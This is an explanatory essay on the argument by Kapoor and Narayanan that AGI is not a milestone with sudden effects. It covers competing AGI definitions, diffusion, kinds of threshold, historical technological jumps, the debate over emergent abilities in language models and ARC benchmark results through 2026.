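# The argument that AGI is not a milestone with discrete consequences

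## The claim and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, unlike a system that can only play chess or translate text. Definitions differ. In 2018 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Companies and governments often treat the arrival of AGI as a milestone after which the economy, the balance between states and the danger from AI would quickly change. In May 2025 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that AGI would not be such a milestone.

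The goal of building machines with general intelligence is older than the term AGI. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg brought the term into circulation in 2002, when Goertzel wanted a book title and a name that would set his field apart from research on single-task systems. The writer Jasmine Sun traced the term's history in *agi (disambiguation)* (jasmi.news, 2025) and found that its meaning has changed since then. Goertzel's definition required some self-understanding and self-control, while later ones mostly compare a system's performance with that of people, often in paid jobs.

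Kapoor and Narayanan published *AGI is not a milestone* on 1 May 2025 in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, since renamed AI as Normal Technology. The essay's subtitle is "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". It appeared shortly after OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and use other software while working through a problem. The economist Tyler Cowen had called o3 AGI, and sceptics had given the usual reply that nobody agrees on what AGI means. Kapoor and Narayanan thought this was true but beside the point, because if AGI were so momentous, its arrival ought to be obvious.

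### Four claims

The essay contains four claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

Part of the claim is that no abrupt change in a system's properties marks the point at which it becomes AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan asked readers to imagine a system with o3's design but far more competence, which always finds the right web page and runs whatever code a task needs. Engineering and further training would be enough to produce it. It would beat any person at chess by downloading a chess program, and it would plausibly meet some definitions of AGI. It would also fail at many real-world tasks, and it could not learn a skill from experience unless its makers trained it again. The example shows that AGI could be reached gradually, but not that it must be. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a sudden improvement in AI methods need not coincide with the point that people call AGI,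 not that such improvements never happen.

The claim about impact has an economic part and a geopolitical part. Kapoor and Narayanan regard AI as a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy comes to use, like electricity or computing. Such technologies have their effect through diffusion, as they spread into regular use and work, organisations and law change to accommodate them. Diffusion took decades in earlier cases, and they expect the same of AI, so they think a laboratory reaching AGI would cause no immediate economic shock. They answer only "maybe" to whether AGI might eventually unlock growth of 10% a year, because faster growth would require removing bottlenecks that have little to do with AI.

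They argue that the first country to build AGI would not gain lasting dominance, because hundreds of thousands of specialists, most of them in private companies, know how to build AI models, and nobody can keep secrets at that scale. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. They saw the real American advantage as digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training, which help a country to use AI whoever invented it. The essay leaves out military AI, which they put off to later work. This is a sizeable gap in an argument about world order, because armed forces may be able to use a new capability without waiting for a whole economy to reorganise.

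Kapoor and Narayanan also deny that AI development has a critical point after which people can no longer stay in control. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do on specified tasks, from power, which also depends on the access and permissions people give it. They think companies have strong commercial incentives not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and that regulation can strengthen those incentives where necessary. They see no reason for the incentives to reverse at a point arbitrarily labelled AGI. The claim therefore depends on those incentives, and it applies more directly to AI that companies deploy than to AI they are still testing.

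The remaining practical claim is that a company's declaration that it has built AGI, under whatever definition, gives businesses, developers and policymakers no reason to do anything differently. Companies have motives for declaring AGI that are unrelated to what the system can do. Investors may have funded them on the promise of AGI, and a reputation for leadership attracts customers and staff. On the day a system is released, nobody knows whether it will transform anything. Nobody could meaningfully call it AGI until long afterwards, when the label would be of little use for planning.

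Several declarations that AGI had arrived came in 2026, and they relied on different tests. In January, the novelist Robin Sloan announced in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* that generality had arrived and that nobody would ever know exactly when. For the investment firm Sequoia, in Sequoia's *2026*, one test was whether a customer could "hire" an AI agent. The analyst firm Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applied a definition Forrester had published 13 months before and judged that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met it. Forrester told its clients that the new label should change their next planning meeting, which Kapoor and Narayanan say a label should not do. These declarations don't settle whether AGI exists, but they suggest that the word alone carries little information about what has changed.

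Kapoor and Narayanan allowed one exception, recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the methods for building AI, so that each generation speeds the making of the next. They doubted that it could accelerate without limit because of the cost of computing, the need for data that only social or real-world interaction can supply, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. But they conceded that they might be wrong, that self-improvement could bring some discontinuities in impact, and that society needs early warning of it. They treated it as separate from AGI, since a system might meet a definition of AGI while remaining far from self-improvement, or vice versa.

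### The contrast with the Manhattan Project

Much of the intuition that AGI is a milestone comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the bomb was a sensible milestone because its success was observable and its effect was immediate. Nobody could doubt that a nuclear explosion had happened, and the bombs contributed to a quick end to the war, after which a new order between states followed. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AGI to be hard to recognise and its effects to be gradual, whereas many people expect it to resemble the bomb in both respects.

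The claim that AGI would be hard to recognise and the claim that it would have no immediate effects need separate arguments. A system could go unrecognised as AGI and still change a great deal within a year, much as an epidemic can be well under way before any laboratory has identified the virus. The expectation that the effects will be slow therefore depends on how quickly the technology spreads, and disputes over definitions give it little support.

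Some in the United States have called for a "Manhattan Project for AGI". Kapoor and Narayanan object that a government running one could not tell when it had finished or how much more it had to spend. They make a related point about American export controls on the hardware for AI development. Supporters concede that the controls will widen the lead over China by no more than a few months, which matters little if the effects of AI take decades to arrive. If the effects came within a year or two, though, a few months might matter a great deal.

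### AI as normal technology

The milestone essay grew out of a longer one, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on 15 April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase to describe present-day AI as a tool rather than a humanlike intelligence, to predict that this will remain true for the foreseeable future, and to argue that people can and should stay in control of AI, which they say does not require drastic policy or technical breakthroughs. They offered the essay as a worldview and described their predictions as a median outcome, without attaching probabilities to them.

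The word "normal" misleads many readers, because Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They expect AI to be transformative. They also expect its capabilities to keep increasing, perhaps indefinitely, and a growing share of human jobs to consist of specifying tasks for AI systems and supervising them. They argue that change will be gradual because of the steps between an advance and its effects. Invention produces a new AI method, innovation turns it into a product, and diffusion brings the product into ordinary use, and each step has its own speed limit. On this view, methods can improve suddenly, but sudden economic effects are impossible or at least implausible.

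Interest in the normal technology view surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, and some readers took the disappointment as confirmation. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected this support in September 2025, when they restated their thesis and renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They explained that their timelines were slow because impacts would be gradual even while capabilities advanced rapidly. They summarized the thesis as a long causal chain between capability and impact. Benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, they argued, so there are many points at which people can shape them. Many of the limits on a system's power lie outside the system, so improving its design cannot remove them.

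Narayanan and Kapoor called the claim that technology affects society through a long chain of steps very weak, close to a tautology for anyone who shares their picture of how that process works. Their claim about AGI is stronger. A long chain would still produce a sudden effect if every step were fast, so they also need the premise that the steps are slow and will stay slow as AI improves. They hold that premise, citing electricity and computing as their main precedents, but a reader could accept that the chain exists and still doubt that it is slow.

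Their treatment of self-improvement has also changed. In the September 2025 restatement, they maintained that the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, and conceded only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. The exception had become prominent by July 2026, when Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but still insisted that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

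The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell in June 2026, noted that their full argument emerges only across several texts, beginning with their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. He thought the word "normal" mattered most because it places the burden of proof on those who expect the coming decades to be unlike anything before them. He objected that Narayanan and Kapoor rely too heavily on resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and adapt, and neglect the few investors and companies that stand to profit from AI. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, also relies on resilience. It sets out the downsides of emergency-style state powers over AI and proposes measures that don't require them.

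### Other routes to a similar conclusion

Sun traced the history of the word and similarly concluded that AGI is better understood as an aspiration that holds a community together than as a concrete technical milestone. She too contrasted it with nuclear weapons, which a country either has or lacks. She predicted that a company would declare AGI, people would argue over whether it counts, and the outside world would look the same as the day before. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and co-authors argue that researchers should stop treating AGI as their guiding goal.

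The most radical of these accounts is *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi. It traces the expectation of a single transforming moment to science fiction of the 1990s, and argues instead that a "Long Industrial Revolution" has been under way for two centuries. It groups language models with markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what many people know into a form that others can use. An earlier paper they wrote with two colleagues in *Science*, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), made the same case and rejected the idea that such models are intelligent agents. Farrell and Shalizi disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about forecasting. They think the social consequences are impossible to predict, so they offer no support for the estimate of decades.

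### The opposing camp, and why the question matters

Two weeks before *AI as Normal Technology* appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published in Programmable Mutter, Farrell describes how the two papers came to stand for opposite sides of the debate. Alexander wrote a rebuttal, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, and a 2026 essay on the LessWrong forum, *AI is not normal technology*, makes several of the same points with another year of evidence. Much of the disagreement is about AI self-improvement, which Alexander treats as a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design cannot remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems.

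In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson found that ordinary growth and American unemployment below 5% fitted the normal technology view. If that view were wrong, he wrote, the first country to cross a threshold of AI self-improvement might gain a durable advantage. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of reaching that threshold by 2028 at 60%. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts began in early 2026 to predict an imminent "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle of self-improvement, after a year of scepticism about short timelines.

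Governments already treat AGI as a milestone. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, reported that President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Belief in the milestone can affect decisions long before anyone reaches it. Farrell and Shalizi recall asking a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the American federal administration, whether dismissing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person saw no problem, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to abolish most of the posts anyway. This is one anecdote about one official circle, but Kapoor and Narayanan wrote against exactly this reasoning.

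Companies have also written the milestone into contracts. In 2025 Sun, drawing on reporting by The Information, described an agreement under which Microsoft would lose its right to use OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, which the two companies had defined for this purpose as systems capable of earning $100 billion in profits. Under such a clause, declaring AGI has a practical consequence even if nothing else changes that day. A law that took effect at a general level of capability would work the same way. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, such provisions would take effect at a moment with no special importance for the economy or for safety. But a government that waited for visible effects might act too late if their opponents are right about self-improvement.

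## What "milestone" can mean, and which meaning the claim denies

Kapoor and Narayanan's best-known opponents do not expect anything to jump on the day a laboratory reaches AGI. Much of the dispute therefore depends on what a milestone marks. On a graph of risk or economic impact against AI capability, at least four different features could be called a milestone.

A milestone could mark a jump, also called a discontinuity, where a very small gain in capability brings a large change in risk or impact. On a graph of impact against capability, the jump is a vertical step. However small the gain in capability across the step, the change in impact stays large.

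A milestone could also mark a point where impact rises steeply but smoothly with capability. Over a short enough stretch of that rise, half the gain in capability brings about half the change in impact. Someone who checks only once a year may be unable to tell a steep rise from a jump.

A feedback threshold is a point past which a process reinforces itself. The curve doesn't jump there, but it turns from flat to climbing. A decision threshold is the point at which the best action changes. It depends on how the risk compares with the downsides of acting to address it, so the curve needs no special shape there.

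### How an infection crosses a threshold

The spread of an infection shows how a feedback threshold works. The reproduction number is the average number of people whom each infected person infects, and it can rise slowly from 0.9 to 1.1 over a few weeks as people spend more time indoors. Suppose 100 people are infected. At 0.9 they infect 90 others, who infect 81, and the outbreak dies out after about 1,000 cases. At 1.1 they infect 110, who infect 121, and about 11,700 people catch the disease in the fiftieth round. The two outbreaks differ by only 20 cases after the first round, and a doctor would notice nothing special on the day the number passed 1.

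Even the final size of the epidemic does not jump when the reproduction number passes 1. In the simplest textbook model, where everybody mixes with everybody and nobody is immune at the start, a reproduction number of 1.01 leads to about 2% of the population being infected, 1.1 to about 18% and 1.5 to about 58%. The curve of final size stays at zero until the reproduction number reaches 1, then bends upwards. People who expect AI to speed up AI research have a similar bend in mind.

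The same epidemic also has a steep rise and a decision threshold. Once the number of cases is growing, it can climb very fast, and a health authority that needs a month to open new hospital wards has to decide a month before they are needed. Both can happen without a jump, so showing that there is no jump does not rule out the other kinds of milestone.

### A safeguard that starts to pay

A decision threshold can fall at an unremarkable point on a curve. Suppose the expected yearly loss from AI accidents and misuse doubles with each step of capability. A safeguard costs 10 a year, in the same units, and prevents 90% of the loss.

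| Step of capability | Expected yearly loss | Loss prevented | Gain after paying 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | −9.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | −8.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.6 | −6.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.2 | −2.8 |
| 5 | 16 | 14.4 | +4.4 |
| 6 | 32 | 28.8 | +18.8 |

The safeguard first becomes worthwhile at step 5, because the break-even loss of about 11.1 falls between steps 4 and 5. Nothing else changes there. The loss doubles between those steps, just as it does between steps 1 and 2.

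Suppose the safeguard takes two steps to build. To have it working at step 5, someone must order it at step 3, when the expected loss is 4 and the safeguard would prevent only 3.6 of it, too little to justify its cost on present losses alone. A buyer who waited until step 5 to order it would not have it until step 7. If each step lasts a year, the delay would forfeit the gains of steps 5 and 6, which total 23.2.

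The position of the threshold depends on the safeguard as much as on the AI. If the safeguard cost 5, it would be worth having from step 4, and if it cost 20, only from step 6. If AI progress sped up so that building the safeguard took three steps instead of two, someone would have to order it at step 2. Nobody could find this threshold by testing an AI system alone, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's point that impact depends on a system's surroundings as well as the system itself. In the example, someone still has to act at a particular level of capability, before any large loss has occurred.

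### Alexander's Everest comparison

Scott Alexander argued against the normal technology view in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, but he agreed that progress would be continuous. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted a gradual increase in the automation of AI development, with no "singular, discontinuous moment" at which recursive self-improvement arrives. Alexander replied that "there are no discontinuities in our model" either, referring to the model behind *AI 2027*. Exponential curves are continuous, and so are curves that grow faster than exponentially. He compared them to the face of Mount Everest, where two points a millimetre apart are at almost the same height but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it".

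This reply concedes the literal claim that AGI will bring no discontinuity. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, took the same position in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote with Narayanan and Kapoor for Asterisk. They expect progress to be continuous but to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research. They also expect AI to stop being a normal technology gradually, perhaps somewhat before any system matches top people at virtually everything. When Alexander writes of a "profound jump in capabilities", he means, in context, a large rise in a short time.

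Alexander objects to the inference that a smooth change must be manageable. He is right about that, since a smooth change can still happen too fast for any institution that needs years to respond. But the Everest comparison cannot show that the curve for AI is steep, because a gentle hill is smooth too. The evidence for steepness has to come from the AI Futures Project's forecasts of how much AI would speed up its own development, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject those forecasts.

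Alexander is also describing how capability changes over time, while Kapoor and Narayanan are mainly concerned with how impact follows from capability. Capability could rise as steeply as Everest while its economic effects trailed years behind, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect such a lag however fast capability advances. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they complained that Alexander "mostly talks past us", which is partly fair here. His comparison is the strongest objection to their view where impact can follow capability quickly, above all inside AI companies.

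Both sides agree in the joint statement on a limit to the normal technology view: if strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top people, were developed and deployed within a decade, the result would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a system would have to learn from the real world, at the pace the real world allows, and could not be built in a laboratory alone. Its early arrival would mean their framework had failed. AGI in this demanding sense would therefore at least be a milestone in the debate between the two sides.

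### How often technologies have jumped

In 2015, before the current dispute, the research group AI Impacts began collecting cases to find out how often technologies jump and whether AI was likely to do so on its way to human-level ability. It last revised the results substantially in 2020. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 and had been growing by 2 a year, and five years later an invention took it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of growth at the earlier rate, and it arrived in 5, so the jump is worth 95 years.

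The group studied 38 trends, including bridge lengths, the altitude of man-made objects and the price of books. Twenty had at least one jump of more than 10 years, and 12 had a jump of more than 100 years that clearly broke with the earlier pattern. Ten events caused these larger jumps, among them the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. The researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. Neither of the two AI trends, chess program strength and image recognition accuracy, contained a jump of even 10 years. Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, was one of the study's main authors.

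Some of the jumps came from smooth progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary of the same research, describes how aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually from 1903. They could not compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first plane to do so, in 1919, travelled about four times as fast as the record-holding liners, so years of small improvements showed up in the speed record all at once. Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern in 1957. Grace points out that someone watching the trends in rocketry could have predicted that jump.

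Steady improvement in a tool can suddenly change what people use it for if the tool is useless for some purpose below a minimum standard. Nearly complete automation of a job might work this way. This mechanism is a difficulty for anyone who argues that smooth gains in capability will have a smooth impact.

The nuclear bomb, which Kapoor and Narayanan contrast with AGI, has a feedback threshold because a chain reaction sustains itself only above a critical mass of material. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. So a feedback threshold in the physics can produce a jump in what people can build, although a threshold and a jump are distinct ideas.

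However, large jumps did not reliably have large effects. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship that seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. Grace found that single features of products, such as the size of ships, jumped about 4.6 times per trend, compared with 0.7 times for all other measures. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that a technology's properties are only loosely linked to its impact, although few of the trends measured anything close to social value.

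Whether an event counts as a jump also depends on the curve that people expected beforehand. Compared with steady exponential growth, the *Great Eastern* came about 400 years early. But the size of Royal Navy ships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity by the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. In fact, shipbuilders apparently took about forty years to exceed it on many measures. The case partly supports both sides, because a smooth curve can accelerate as sharply as Alexander fears, but this one ran into a limit that could not be predicted from the curve.

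Grace also noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those the change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a jump matters partly as a warning of faster progress ahead.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The history of earlier technologies is only an indirect guide to AI. Language models seemed to offer direct evidence when researchers noticed that larger models could do things that smaller ones could not do at all. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on three-digit addition stayed close to zero until the models reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and then rose sharply. On a test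 of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected a flaw in the basic design, but Google's PaLM did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters, without the redesign they had suggested.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the suddenness came mostly from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of an *L*-digit answer right with probability *p*. If a test gives credit only when every digit is right, the model's score is about *p*^*L*. For a five-digit answer, as *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98, the score goes from 3% to 17%, 59% and 90%. Someone looking only at the score would see almost no progress and then a rapid climb, although the model was improving all along.

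Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the errors in each answer instead of marking it right or wrong, the sudden rise disappeared. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six of these tests, small models were becoming less wrong while their scores stayed near chance. They doubted that scoring could be the whole explanation, because abrupt gains also appeared on tests that didn't require multi-step answers.

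Later work has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and compared them by training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On four of the twelve tests, which used exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues scored the exam questions by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, instead of marking answers right or wrong. The curve of scores against loss bends but doesn't jump, like the curve for the size of an epidemic, though nothing in the experiment suggests that feedback caused the bend.

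Other researchers still report sharper changes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists a few tasks, including translation from French to English, on which performance rose abruptly even with partial credit. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in miniature models and likens them to the leaps of GPT-3 and PaLM. This comparison is less well supported than the result itself, because much of the evidence for those leaps consists of the kind of test scores that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) judges the evidence incomplete, partly because researchers have to rule out that a model memorised the answers.

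The question was still open in 2026. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces emergent abilities and immediately adds that their suddenness "has been contested". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds across different scoring rules, prompts and slices of test data, and if researchers can find a mechanism inside the model.

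For milestones, though, the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters. A company that wants an AI system to complete a 20-step job cares whether the job gets done. If the system gets each step right 90% of the time, and errors are independent, it finishes about 12% of jobs. At 99% it finishes about 82%. So on Schaeffer and colleagues' account, the model's properties don't jump, but its usefulness can still rise steeply. The rise is gentler where people can check the work and correct wrong steps, as they often can. If the underlying improvement is smooth, someone who measures it may also be able to predict the rise.

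### What the essay denies

In their AI Snake Oil essay, Kapoor and Narayanan use several phrases for what they deny, not all with the same meaning. When they write that AGI is not "a discontinuity in the properties or impacts of AI systems", they are denying a jump. The evidence on language models mostly supports them on properties, although it leaves room for exceptions. The record of earlier technologies shows that jumps in impact are possible, but it gives no reason to expect one exactly where people apply the label AGI.

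The subtitle's phrase "sudden impacts" covers fast, continuous change as well as jumps. An economic upheaval that unfolded smoothly over twelve months would be sudden by any ordinary standard. Kapoor and Narayanan argue against such a steep rise on the grounds that diffusion takes decades, and this argument doesn't depend on whether any curve is continuous. They also doubt that AI research can speed up without limit, but they intend their framework to hold even if capabilities rise steeply.

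They also reject "a critical point" at which people could no longer stay in control. The phrase suggests a feedback threshold or a point of no return, and they answer it by distinguishing capability from power. They make an exception for feedback in AI research. Although they have doubts about it, they allow that it might bring "some discontinuities in impact". They treat it as separate from AGI, so the essay leaves room for a feedback threshold, and even a jump, without assuming that either would come with AGI.

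Kapoor and Narayanan's boldest claim is that a declaration of AGI is "not an actionable event", because it denies that AGI is a decision threshold. As the safeguard example shows, this does not follow from the absence of a jump. They also need the premise that the label AGI tells people too little about gains and losses to change what they should do. They argue for this premise, but it concerns only that label and does not rule out more specific decision thresholds.

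Narayanan and Kapoor have since adopted thresholds of this more specific kind. In September 2025 they announced in AI as Normal Technology a plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system that would identify when agents cross capability thresholds for transformative effects in particular fields. They described these thresholds as "necessary but not always sufficient conditions for impact". A necessary condition marks the earliest point at which the impact could begin, which is useful to know for anyone whose safeguards take a long time to build. The essay had denied that any clear capability threshold has particular significance. The two positions are consistent only if that denial applies to general thresholds such as AGI and not to specific ones.

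## Whether anyone could tell that AGI had arrived

Kapoor and Narayanan reject AGI as a trigger for action partly because they think nobody could identify it in time. In the AI Snake Oil essay they describe the many competing definitions as a symptom of a deeper problem. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect it to have.
2. Anyone who wants to identify AGI when a laboratory builds it has to define it by properties of the system itself.
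3. The link between a system's properties and its effects is loose, because the effects depend heavily on the surroundings in which people use the system.
4. On the day of release, therefore, nobody can know whether a system will transform anything.
5. So people can meaningfully identify AGI only in retrospect.

The conclusion does not quite follow. If a system's properties make it AGI, a laboratory could check them on the day of release. People would have to wait only if AGI were defined partly by its effects, which the second premise rules out. The argument works better as a dilemma, because a label that people can verify at release implies little about a system's effects, and they would have to wait to verify one that guarantees large effects.

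The dilemma is more serious if a system's properties are only loosely linked to its effects. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the effects are "yet to be determined" at release, meaning that they depend on choices people have not yet made. But even a loose link can support a forecast, just as insurers can tell that some drivers are riskier than others without knowing which ones will crash. A definition based on properties would be useful if the systems that met it were much more likely to transform the economy than the systems that didn't.

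Narayanan and Kapoor went further in September 2025, writing in AI as Normal Technology that people might not know AGI had been built even after the fact. They blamed both an imprecise concept and poor measurement. They thought researchers could greatly improve the measurement.

### Three kinds of definition

Kapoor and Narayanan sort definitions of AGI into three groups, based on a system's impact on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in controlled settings, and find a fatal flaw in each.

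OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI is based on impact, since it requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it potentially very useful, because a system that met it would unquestionably matter. But they object that it describes the state of the world. Whether AI outperforms people at their jobs depends at least as much on how organisations use it as on the system, so a laboratory cannot test whether a system meets the definition.

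Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a medical researcher, whose work can include large experiments on people. They think society should not and will not let AI systems run such experiments on their own. So an AI system could not do the researcher's job, however capable it was. This also means a regulator could bring a system closer to being AGI by changing a rule, even if the software stayed the same.

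Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that nobody would know what the system could do with permission until AI was in use everywhere, because no simulation reproduces the mess of real work convincingly enough. They admit that the medical case may be extreme but think similar bottlenecks arise in virtually every job. Their argument depends on this wider claim, which the medical example alone can't establish. Translating a manual or fixing a website requires no permission comparable to that for a clinical trial.

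The obstacles can also change. In November 2026, when they announced a research organisation called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) returned to medicine in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They agreed that clinical trials limit what AI can do for medicine because they take years, but they called this the starting point of the analysis and asked whether drug testing could become faster, for instance through computer simulation.

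Definitions based on internal workings require a system to understand cause and effect, reason, plan and learn new skills as people do. Goertzel's original definition, which requires self-understanding, is one of these. Researchers cannot easily observe these properties directly, so they use behaviour as a proxy. The best-known proxy is the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Kapoor and Narayanan say that developers always turn out to be able to build systems that pass such tests without humanlike internals. They also expect transformative effects long before AI is humanlike in every respect, so these definitions would identify AGI too late.

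They then set the family aside because they are not interested in internals for their own sake. That dismissal is too quick, because their own doubts about a more competent o3 rest partly on its inability to learn from experience without retraining. How a system learns is part of its internals, and it matters to any employer who wants to give that system a new task.

The most common definitions of AGI rely on behaviour, usually scores on standardised tests called benchmarks. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Kapoor and Narayanan object that such definitions encourage developers to build systems that beat the benchmark without being useful. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence,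 Where's the Finish Line?* that a machine with a good bar exam score cannot necessarily do what a person with the same score can do.

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a more careful scheme, which grades systems on six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", and separates narrow systems from general ones. They placed ChatGPT at "Emerging", the lowest level of AGI. Scientific American noted that the scheme did not specify which tasks to test, how many of them a system must perform to count as general, or how to measure the human skill used for comparison. Without those details, two laboratories could apply it honestly to the same model and reach different grades.

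### o3 in April 2025

OpenAI's o3 was an early test of the belief that people will know AGI when they see it. Tyler Cowen said o3 was AGI, and the business-school professor Ethan Mollick called it a jagged AGI, meaning it was excellent at some tasks and poor at others. Others thought its improvements were marginal.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, collected some contrary evidence. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. On 22 April 2025 it reported that o3, at a medium setting, had scored 2.9% on its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Members of the public averaged 60%. At higher settings, the model failed to answer or ran out of time on the large majority of tasks.

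Kapoor and Narayanan guessed that people disagreed because they had different kinds of work in mind. o3 could compare products on the web reasonably well, a task where mistakes do little harm. But nobody had yet released a useful AI agent for booking travel, which most people find easy. The gap between a general ability and a useful product varies so much between fields that two people can watch the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

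This explains the disagreement, but some answers are still better than others. A system that scores 3% where ordinary people score 60% clearly fails any definition that requires it to learn new things as well as people do. Failing a test that every general intelligence ought to pass can show that a system is not AGI, even if passing would prove little. So observers in 2025 had better grounds for saying that AGI had not arrived than Kapoor and Narayanan's word "unobservable" suggests.

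### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

ARC Prize's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small, game-like environments that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The foundation tested 458 people for *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, and in April 2026 it cited the results as evidence that "we do not yet have AGI".

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the model. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the highest effort setting,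 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. The 99.9% came from a lower effort setting.

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about harnesses in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier OpenAI model scored 7.8% in the official test and 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with retained reasoning and condensed context. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out software built for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, if developers report them and the cost.

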